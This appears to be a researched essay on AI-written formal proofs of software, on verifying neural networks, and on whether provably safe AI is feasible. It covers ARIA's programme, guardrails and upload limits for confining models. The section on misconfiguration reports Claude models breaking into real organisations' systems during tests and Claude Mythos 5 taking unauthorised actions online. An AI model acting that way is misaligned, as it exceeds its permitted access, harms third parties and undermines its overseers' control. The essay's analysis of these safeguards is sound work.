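All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on widely used software. For each library, programmers had already written at least one entry point, a short function that passes the fuzzer's data to the library. To turn such a test into a theorem, the researchers replaced "the data tried so far" with "all data below a certain size":

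for every input b smaller than 64 MB, running the program on b ends in a normal exit

A normal exit means no crash, memory error or failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). An assertion is a check that programmers put in their own code.

Here is the kind of bug that separates the theorem from the test. Suppose a file begins with a 32-bit number n, followed by n bytes of data. Before reading the data, the library checks that

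n + 4 ≤ length of the file

In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum wraps around past zero for the four largest values of n, much as it did in Lean's runtime. All four pass the check, and the library then reads far past the end of the file. A random n triggers the error about once in a billion tests, although good fuzzers improve the odds by trying extreme values. A proof has to show that any data passing the check fits in the file, which is false for those four values.

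Claude proved theorems of this form for 239 entry points. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) and *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) both put the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines, which is hard to reconcile with either number.

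Proofs on this scale use a lot of computing, and Anthropic's largest mathematical proof gives some idea of how much. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that agents used about six billion output tokens (a token is typically a short word or part of one) to write 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. That is about 460 tokens per line, including failed attempts.

The work on libraries also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude prepared fixes for these bugs, which may be more useful to users than the theorems because a correction to the C code helps on every processor. The proofs cover only programs compiled for RISC-V processors with a small C library called musl, and the researchers acknowledge that most people run the same libraries on x86 or ARM with a larger one, glibc.

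The security companies Zellic and V12 started work on this gap in mid-September 2026. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof that covers a complete run of one x86 program with glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The function that compares two pieces of text shows why this is harder than verifying the RISC-V system. The musl version used on the RISC-V system has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and glibc calls it before the program's own code starts. The result is still an early one. The proof assumes one particular processor model and that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and it does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up.

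### AlphaProof Code and Signal

A library can avoid every crash and still send a secret message to the wrong person. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced proofs of security properties for code from Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Its system, AlphaProof Code, divides the work as follows:

1. People decide which security properties the program should have.
2. A specification agent states them in Lean.
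3. Other agents, based on Google's Gemini Carbon model, search for proofs.
4. Lean's proof checker accepts or rejects each proof.

Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. DeepMind published the files, so others can check them (Newzroom dot Africa, *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security*, 2026).

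The proofs cover the machine instructions of a small program, not the whole Signal app. DeepMind built the program around Signal's library, libsignal, to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages, so the proofs don't cover group chats. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the length of the proof as about 6.5 million lines, while the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives it only as "over three million". The difference doesn't affect what the proofs establish.

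A more useful number is the roughly 26,000 lines that users have to trust. An error in these lines could make a valid proof misleading. They are only 0.4% of the longer count, but about five times as long as seL4's abstract specification.

DeepMind checked for such errors by putting two previously corrected faults back into separate copies of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is a good test because an overly weak specification would have allowed the faults. For example, a program that encrypted every message with the same published key would satisfy a specification that required only encryption. Two faults are a small sample, though, and DeepMind's researchers knew about both when they chose them.

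### How these proofs compare with seL4's

The closest counterpart to seL4 is a verified version of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students use. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two researchers at MIT, verified it using Claude Code (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Zeldovich also co-wrote the Anthropic study.

| | What the proof covers | Main property | What people still have to trust |
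|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | Functional correctness | Compiler, assembly code, boot code, hardware, Isabelle |
| xv6 | 8,725 machine instructions | The kernel keeps its invariants, and a few commands print only what they should | Model of the computer, Rocq |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 compiled test programs | No crashes on inputs under 64 MB | Model of the processor and Linux, Rocq |
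| AlphaProof Code | One compiled program that uses libsignal | Chosen security properties | About 26,000 lines, Lean |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished in 102 days, starting from little more than an idea. If both worked full-time, the project took a little over half a person-year, compared with 20.5 person-years for seL4's specifications, general tools and proofs. The 1.6 million lines of Rocq come to about 240 per line of source code, ten times seL4's ratio. But nobody has to write the proof by hand or read it, so its length is much less of a drawback than it would have been in 2009.

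They designed the framework themselves and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents added up to about three times the length of their paper. Few people could have written those instructions. The human hours behind the other two projects are harder to compare, because four calendar weeks could mean one person's work or twenty people's.

seL4 still has the stronger guarantees. Its proofs show that every kernel call does what the specification says and eventually finishes, and further proofs cover confidentiality. The xv6 theorem does not show that programs keep making progress, or that one program cannot learn another's secrets. On the other hand, it covers several processor cores sharing one kernel, which nobody has yet proved for seL4. It also covers the boot code, the assembly code, address translation and a disk controller that writes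 directly to memory, all of which seL4's proofs leave as assumptions.

Proofs about machine code don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they do depend on a model of the processor, which can also be wrong. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model they were relying on. Proof checkers have also had bugs, including Lean's in 2026.

All three of the newer projects verified existing software. By contrast, seL4's designers had changed their kernel to suit the proof, and HACMS made progress partly by giving up on existing code. xv6 was written without verification in mind, and apart from the bug fixes it needed only minor changes. The MIT researchers have since moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean. If agents can do that, repairing a proof after a change to the kernel should also take much less work than it did for the seL4 team, who once spent a year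 on the repairs for a single feature.

### Specifications as the new bottleneck

As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more that they prove the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such expertise, but they support the claim with evidence from several studies.

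When an AI system writes its own formal description of a program and proves something about that description, the proof may not hold for the program itself. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a widely used database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned essentially a textbook description of Raft, the protocol that Etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

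A theorem can also be true only because its condition can never be met. In another test, researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system's Lean version declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, including 51. In a further study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% matched the meaning of the originals.

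Tolmach and Klaus overstate the specification work when they say that seL4 took years of it before any proof mattered. Klein and colleagues recorded half a person-year for writing both specifications, against 11 person-years for the two proofs. The proofs then exposed about 250 errors in those specifications, so the two kinds of work were hard to separate. Still, the figures support the main argument. If AI had cut the proof labour by 95%, it would have fallen to 0.55 person-years, and specification would have become about half of the work without becoming any harder.

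Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways. One is to prove theorems about machine code, which avoids the Etcd mistake because the program in the theorem is the one that runs. Leip points out that the processor model only has to be built once, since every later proof can reuse it.

Many specifications also exist already in another form. Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from fuzz tests. For the zlib code in the Linux kernel, Claude proved agreement with the published standard, which is a much stronger property than the absence of crashes. When programmers translate or reorganise a program, the old version can serve as the specification of the new one. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that automates this for translations from Rocq to Lean, and argues that much new software is a variation on something older. A faithful translation keeps the old version's bugs, so a perfect translation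 of Klein's one-line division program would still divide by zero.

A kernel proof needs an intermediate specification for every function, but people need to read only the final theorem and the definitions it uses. Agents can help write the intermediate specifications, because a wrong one will usually make the larger proof fail and cannot make a false final theorem pass. For xv6, the final theorem describes what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the only output allowed is `hello world` or one of a short list of error messages.

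Even a computer that never printed anything would satisfy this theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out, and note that running xv6 and typing the command is enough to show that it does print. The lack of a confidentiality guarantee is harder to notice, because a reader would have to think of confidentiality to see that the theorem does not cover it. A program could leak another program's data without printing it and still meet all the theorem's requirements for the screen.

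## What has been proved about AI systems themselves

AI systems can now prove theorems about ordinary programs, but researchers have proved far fewer theorems about AI systems themselves. A neural network is a program whose basic operations are simple. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called parameters, adds the results, applies a basic function and repeats this many times. Programmers can usually explain why their code should work, but training sets a network's parameters automatically, and nobody can explain most of them.

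Researchers have tried to prove claims about what a trained network computes, about how an AI system affects the world around it, and about the ordinary software and hardware that run a model.

### Proving that a small change makes no difference

The most studied claim about a trained network is robustness. Write f(x) for the network's answer to an input x, which is a list of numbers such as the colour values of an image. For a chosen x and distance ε, the claim is:

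if every number in x′ is within ε of the matching number in x, then f(x′) = f(x)

Testing cannot establish this. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and moving each of them by at most one step gives 3³⁰⁷² images. Verifiers instead calculate how far the output can move. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

output = a − b − 0.5

The answer is "yes" if the network's output is above 0. The function max(0, …) is a ReLU, a very common choice for neurons. For x = 2, a is 2, b is 1 and the output is 0.5, so the answer is "yes".

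Suppose ε is 0.2, so x can be anything from 1.8 to 2.2. Then a lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and b between 0.8 and 1.2. The output is at least 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, which proves the claim. This method is called interval bounds.

If ε is 1.2, x runs from 0.8 to 3.2, a from 0.8 to 3.2 and b from 0 to 2.2. The lower bound is now 0.8 − 2.2 − 0.5 = −1.9, which proves nothing. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest a with the largest b, and no single x produces both. Splitting the range at x = 1, where b becomes active, solves the problem:

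- From 0.8 to 1, b is 0, so the output is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.3.
- From 1 to 3.2, the output is x − (x − 1) − 0.5 = 0.5.

The best verifiers also combine bounds with splitting the problem into cases, but their bounds account for how neurons depend on each other. Each neuron that might be active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

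Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 exactly when the condition "a or b or not c" fails. A method that settled every question about every ReLU network in polynomial time would therefore prove that P = NP, which is still an open question. This result concerns the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier to verify.

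### The 2026 verification competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which Anthropic's Claude Code wrote in two months, came second with 3,108. People proposed the problems with today's tools in mind, so the winner's 94% score doesn't show that verifiers can settle 94% of useful claims.

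The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generators of road images, joined to a network that checks the image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16, a classifier for larger photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

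The table lists the networks that people entered, whether or not any tool settled all their problems. The VGG-16 problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, which are very different tasks. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty when only five inputs can vary.

The transformers matter most for modern AI, because language models have the same basic design. The transformers in that benchmark are shallow and narrow by design, with two or three layers and one standard component replaced by another. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a very small language model has a few billion parameters. That is tens of thousands of times as many as these transformers have.

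Training a network to be easy to verify also lowers its accuracy. One benchmark used networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of these images correctly. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 60.3%, partly because it ran out of time on 14% of the images.

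The proofs deserve less trust than those of seL4. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave only one such answer, while a tool called Agate gave 955, partly because of a late programming error. No small proof checker confirms these results, so users have to trust the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

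Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. Adding −16,777,216, 16,777,216 and 1 in that order gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0. A proof with a tiny margin may therefore be false of the network that actually runs. Hatfield-Dodds argues that rounding makes conclusions about real numbers completely irrelevant, but that goes too far. A proof with a large margin can survive a small rounding error, and one verifier, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

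### Who could write a specification for a network

A robustness specification has to state an input, a distance and the right answer. Anyone with a set of labelled images can write thousands of these specifications, but they cover only inputs within the stated distance of those images. A rotated road sign can be far outside that distance while looking the same to a driver.

The aircraft networks are a better case. Their five inputs are physical quantities that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so aviation engineers could write ten properties about whole regions of the sky.

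Verification is harder for language because sentences must first be converted into numbers. In a benchmark called safeNLP, a small network decides, for example, whether somebody is asking a chatbot if it is human. A language model turns each sentence and several rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains those lists. The verifier has to show that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it. The network has about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the far larger language model that produces the numbers.

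### Compact proofs

Proving a model's accuracy over all possible inputs is more ambitious than proving its robustness around one of them. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to do this for tiny transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. One valid proof is to run the model on every possible input, which takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million, when there are 64 possible numbers and K = 4. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this approach to work.

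A shorter proof needs an explanation of how the model works, which mechanistic interpretability researchers look for in a network's parameters. Here the explanation is roughly that the model gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A verifier program checks how well the explanation fits the parameters and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A wrong explanation makes this minimum uselessly low but not false, much as a faulty tactic in LCF cannot create a false theorem.

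Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding gives shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. The method can therefore grade explanations that people found by other means. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as the method's main value. It also lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

The main obstacle to a proof is whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each push the output up or down by 0.01. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, for a total of 1. If their directions were random, the typical total would be only about 0.1. In a deeper network, these allowances would accumulate across layers until the bound was useless. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of the typical case, which would no longer be proofs.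 The models they studied had a single layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model.

The specification also has to give the right answer for every input, along with how often each input occurs. This takes one line when the task is to find the largest of K numbers. A specification for a chatbot would have to define, in a formal language, a good answer to every question, and nobody knows how to do that.

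### Proofs about effects on the world

People mostly worry about what AI systems will cause, which no theorem about a network's outputs can settle alone. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving an AI system a quantitative guarantee made from three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions can affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
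- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

The world model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and be conservative where possible. For the HACMS ground vehicle that misjudged its braking, a conservative world model might allow for any deceleration from 3 to 6 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the longest stopping distance is then 10² / (2 × 3), or about 16.7 metres, and a controller that always starts braking more than that distance from an obstacle meets the specification "never touch an obstacle".

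On ice, the braking rate might be 1 metre per second squared and the stopping distance 50 metres. The guarantee doesn't apply there, because the world model doesn't include ice. The engineers could add it, but the vehicle would then have to brake 50 metres before every obstacle, even on dry ground, unless it could detect ice reliably.

The same problem limits guarantees about probability. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of an accident is at most one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. The best overall bound is then about 1%, and a better proof won't improve it.

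Control engineers have a well-developed way to get such proofs. They look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls at every step until the system reaches its target. If a controller halves its distance x from the target at each step, x² works, because it falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. Finding such a function can be very hard, so researchers now train a neural network to act as one and have a verifier check it. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a simulated quadcopter that moves in two dimensions, using a network with 275 parameters. The benchmark models the quadcopter's motion with a second small network trained to imitate the physics, so even a perfect proof applies only to that approximation.

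An AI system that talks to people is much harder to verify, because its effects depend on what they do with its answers. A specification that forbids helping anyone make a biological weapon would need a definition of "help" and a world model that covers both biology and the user's skill. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that reality is partly unknown is strong here. It is weaker for a warehouse robot or a power grid, where engineers already rely on models that they have tested for decades.

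### ARIA's changes of plan

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024, was to be the largest test of these ideas. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, and David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* originally promised to develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". The plan was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying it only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

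By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of ARIA's application teams, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Most world models would probably have to be built this way, with specialists supplying the knowledge and mathematicians turning it into models.

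In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme was meant to offer a safer alternative to releasing powerful models to everyone, but ARIA acknowledges on its *Safeguarded AI* page that companies had released such models anyway.

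Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

After more than two years, ARIA's programme, the best-funded attempt at guaranteed safe AI, had moved most of its practical work to proofs about software. This doesn't show that the mathematics failed, because ARIA abandoned the more ambitious stages before anyone had tried them. Theoretical work continues, including projects on certificates for systems that involve chance, and Ammann still hopes to return to power grids and medical devices as the tools improve.

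Ammann's plan is also unusually clear about who should write specifications. A specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and somebody has to choose the limit, a kind of decision that seL4 and CompCert didn't require. Engineers can calculate the trade-offs of a limit, but Ammann wants the people affected to help decide how much risk is acceptable, and is funding research on how to combine their preferences.

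### The software and hardware around a model

A language model runs on conventional software that loads its parameters, handles users' requests and controls what else the model can reach. The methods used to verify seL4 apply directly to this software. seL4's theorems hold even when the programs running on it are malicious, so they would also hold for a neural network that nobody understood. But a confined model could still give bad advice, just as the HACMS camera software could send false pictures.

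ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, lists properties worth proving about this software, such as keeping parameters and prompts secret and isolating customers who share a machine. For two customers A and B, the last of these could take this form:

answer to B (given prompts p and q) = answer to B (given prompts p′ and q)

Here p and p′ are any two prompts from A, q is B's prompt, and any random choices are the same on both sides. This condition compares two runs, as seL4's confidentiality theorem does. Existing software could fail it for a harmless reason, because servers usually process several requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which they add numbers and therefore the rounding. The developers would have to keep the order constant or permit small differences, but those differences might carry information.

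Security engineers can write specifications like this one, and they are short compared with a definition of good advice. Hardware is harder to specify. ARIA notes that processor makers often describe their instructions only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose, and the graphics processors that run most AI models add the complication of thousands of threads running at once.

The work has only just begun. ARIA gave £22 million to eight projects, on subjects ranging from the confinement of AI agents to code on Android devices. In its call, ARIA planned eight-week rounds, each with six weeks of building and proving, a week of attack by an independent red team, and a week of review. In one of the projects, Keystone, Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL aim to build verified software for serving language models. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*,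 describes it as recently started. Donaldson had largely given up on large proofs about ten years earlier, after struggling to verify programs for graphics processors, and returned because AI had become so good at writing proofs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and predicts that it will protect many components but not remove all risk.

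### A fault of configuration

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The instructions said that the models had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that somebody had misconfigured a test environment belonging to another company, and neither company knew that the test machines were connected to the internet.

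Verified network software would not necessarily have helped. The natural theorem about a firewall, which decides what traffic may pass, is:

for every configuration c, the firewall passes exactly the traffic that c allows

If the configuration c mistakenly allows everything, a firewall that meets this specification will let everything through. For a similar reason, ARIA excludes misconfiguration from the main target of its call, along with deception of staff, tampering by suppliers and physical leaks. ARIA estimates that attacks needing none of these account for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cybercrime.

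A proof can cover configuration if the specification includes it:

for every configuration c that passes the check, no test machine can exchange data with the internet

Software would then run the check before each test and block the test if the check failed. The program that sets up seL4's capabilities is a precedent, since it is designed to either produce the intended arrangement or halt. The people running the test would have to write this specification, because only they know what the model should be able to reach, but it might take only a few lines. They would also have to make sure that c described every connection, since traffic through an unlisted second network card would bypass the firewall, and the proof would not cover it.

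Even this would not have prevented a separate incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which the model used to take unauthorised actions. A specification that ruled out such actions would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of an open connection, which again requires a model of the outside world.

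## Whether verified AI safety would come late and only in niches

The record of verified kernels and compilers supports a pessimistic forecast about AI. Written out as an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Proofs of security-critical software came late, decades after researchers first attempted them.
2. The proved software then reached only niches.
3. This happened because most software was not small and stable, had no specification that people could write, was beyond the available tools, or had no buyer willing to pay for a proof.
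4. AI safety has the same problems and less time to solve them.
5. Therefore proofs of AI safety will also come late and only in niches.

### Measuring "late" and "niche"

SRI began designing PSOS in 1973, and Klein's team finished the seL4 proof 36 years later, in 2009. About 31 of those years passed before the seL4 team started, largely because proof tools were too weak. The proof itself took under five years, and up to 12 more passed before the first documented regular use, in Australian Army devices. Verified cryptography came into use faster once it was finished. Firefox shipped HACL*'s code in 2017, the same year that HACL*'s developers published their results and 44 years after SRI began designing PSOS.

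The first premise is therefore true of kernels, but most of the lag was spent waiting for tools. If researchers on provably safe AI also needed 36 years from a prominent 2023 proposal, they would finish in 2059, but they started with far better tools than SRI had.

The natural measure of a niche is the share of systems in use. For every car known to have an seL4-based system, about 4,000 have QNX. Verified cryptography handled about half of browsers' secure connections in 2019, so the second premise is false for cryptography, although the proved code is a tiny part of each browser. Counting verified systems also misses indirect benefits. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose compiler enforces rules that researchers have proved sufficient for memory safety. Nobody has proved the compiler correct, but Rust programmers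 benefit from the researchers' proof without having to write their own.

The contrast between cryptography and kernels is also the best evidence for the third premise, since cryptographic code met all the conditions and spread quickly. But the evidence is thin, because a handful of projects is too few to show which condition mattered most.

### How AI safety compares with kernels

The fourth premise covers two very different things: the software around a model, and the behaviour of the model itself. This table compares each with the position of kernels in 2004, when work on seL4 began:

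| Condition | Software around a model | The model's own behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A small, stable object | Similar | Much worse |
| A specification people can write | Better | Much worse |
| Tools that cope | Much better | Worse |
| A buyer who pays | Better | Uncertain |
| Time to wait | Worse, but proofs now take less time | Worse |

Donaldson quotes a remark from the 1979 critique by De Millo and colleagues that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a significant program if assured that it would remain stable. Nobody can give that assurance about a leading AI model, which its maker will probably replace within months. A released model's parameters can stay fixed, so a proof about them would remain true, but few people might still use the model by the time the proof was finished. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) gives what the US standards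 agency NIST describes as a mathematical proof in favour of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Every such update to a model would need a new safety proof.

The software that runs a model also changes quickly, but its owner can choose to stop changing it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites built only for running models and meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. They would have few features, fixed software, one-way network links, and formally verified protocols between their parts. The seL4 team similarly left features out to make its proof feasible. RAND acknowledges that fixed software and limited connectivity constrain operations, so most customers would probably prefer an ordinary data centre.

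### What people can specify

Software for serving a model has an unusually clear specification, as Donaldson points out. A transformer calculates its next token from its parameters w and the text t so far, and the mathematical definition of that calculation is short. Leaving aside rounding and random choices, the theorem to prove is:

for every w and t, serve(w, t) = transformer(w, t)

The right side is the definition, and the left is the fast program that companies run. That program takes many shortcuts. For example, if two requests begin with the same text, it can process the beginning once and reuse the result. A bug that confused two different beginnings could give one customer an answer based on another's prompt, and a proof would rule this out. But the theorem holds for every w, so if w is the parameters of a model that explains how to make a weapon, the theorem guarantees that the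 server delivers the explanation faithfully.

Limits on data are even easier to specify. *AI Security Priorities* suggests verified network equipment that stops a process or an AI agent from uploading more than a set amount. If a model's parameters take up a terabyte and the limit is a gigabyte a day, stealing them through that connection would take at least 1,000 days without compression. The limit would suit an agent doing research inside a company, but not a popular chatbot, which would use up a gigabyte after about 500,000 answers of 2,000 characters each.

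Both theorems are feasible to prove because neither requires a definition of good behaviour, but they don't cover most of what people fear from AI.

### Tegmark and Omohundro against Dickson

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) are much more ambitious. In *Provably safe systems*, they argue that proof is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. They distinguish AGI merely turning out to be safe from people having very good reason to be confident beforehand that it will be, and they think only proofs can provide such a reason.

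Their plan doesn't require people to understand the AGI. They reason that its calculations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so people should put formal "guardrails" around the actions. An AI system would have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and a simple program could check the proof before the action was taken. LCF divides the work in the same way.

The plan depends on their claim that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems. Andrew Dickson disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect.

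If an error in measuring a system doubles every hour, a measurement accurate to one part in a million is useless after 20 hours, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A measurement a thousand times more accurate stays useful for only ten more hours. Even a proof that used the more accurate measurement could guarantee almost nothing about the following week, because it would have to allow for almost any outcome.

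Omohundro replied in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He wrote that this also answers the objection that no method can decide every question about every program. He expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026 and to lead to a surge in safety applications. Another commenter found the proposals "wildly unrealistic", despite strongly favouring software that comes with its own proof.

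Omohundro was right about theorem proving. Donaldson reports that researchers now routinely write formal proofs that, a few years earlier, usually only specialist groups with years of expertise would have attempted. Applications to software followed. However, this doesn't answer Dickson, who complained about missing rules and data, not the labour of writing proofs. Designing for verification helps where engineers control the surroundings, as in a warehouse with marked lanes and a speed limit, but they cannot redesign a patient's body or an electorate in the same way. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated* about proposals to guarantee biological safety, which he says would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

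*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who goes further and doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible at all, partly because a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics is revised. This objection is weaker than Dickson's. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's laws because the later corrections are too small to matter at that scale. People's knowledge of cells and of each other has much larger gaps, which are evident without any revision of physics.

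### Better tools for code than for networks

Donaldson divides the difficulties of formal methods into four problems of scale: the length of proofs, the limits of automatic search, the engineering needed to handle real programming languages, and the shortage of experts. He cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement. A statement ten times as long would then need a proof about a hundred times as long. That was daunting when people wrote every line, but it matters much less when AI agents do. Donaldson thinks AI also helps with the engineering and the shortage of experts, although he expects fewer people to acquire deep knowledge.

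He is less hopeful about automatic search, because a clever language model cannot reduce the number of cases a problem contains. The best verifiers for neural networks depend on this kind of search, so AI that writes excellent proofs about code may help much less with proofs about a large network. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means they have no known fast general solution. Omohundro's reply applies here, since a result about the hardest cases does not rule out systems designed to be easy to verify.

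One way to avoid the search is to replace the network with a verified program. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool studied it and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the program's algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. People could then run the program instead of the network. Tegmark calls it a toy example. Addition has a short algorithm and an obvious specification, but there is no sign that a chatbot's abilities can be written as a program short enough to understand. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but thinks it would not be a competitive substitute for generally capable AI.

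Even for ordinary code, separate proofs do not automatically combine into one proof. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says that verified systems are mostly isolated from one another. seL4's proof is in Isabelle, CompCert's is in Rocq and HACL*'s is in F*, so combining them into one theorem about a server would require connecting three logics and several descriptions of C. AI could make these connections easier to make, as the MIT team's move from Rocq to Lean suggests.

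### Who would pay

Companies bought CompCert when a proof replaced an expense they already had. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* describes a similar opportunity for AI in work where people must now supervise the system at every step. A guarantee good enough to remove some of that supervision would save money immediately. So far this is only a hope, and ARIA has turned most of its practical work towards cybersecurity. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2026), a newsletter by an early supporter of the programme, calls the original idea "controversial scifi" and expects the programme's new director to pursue security applications aggressively.

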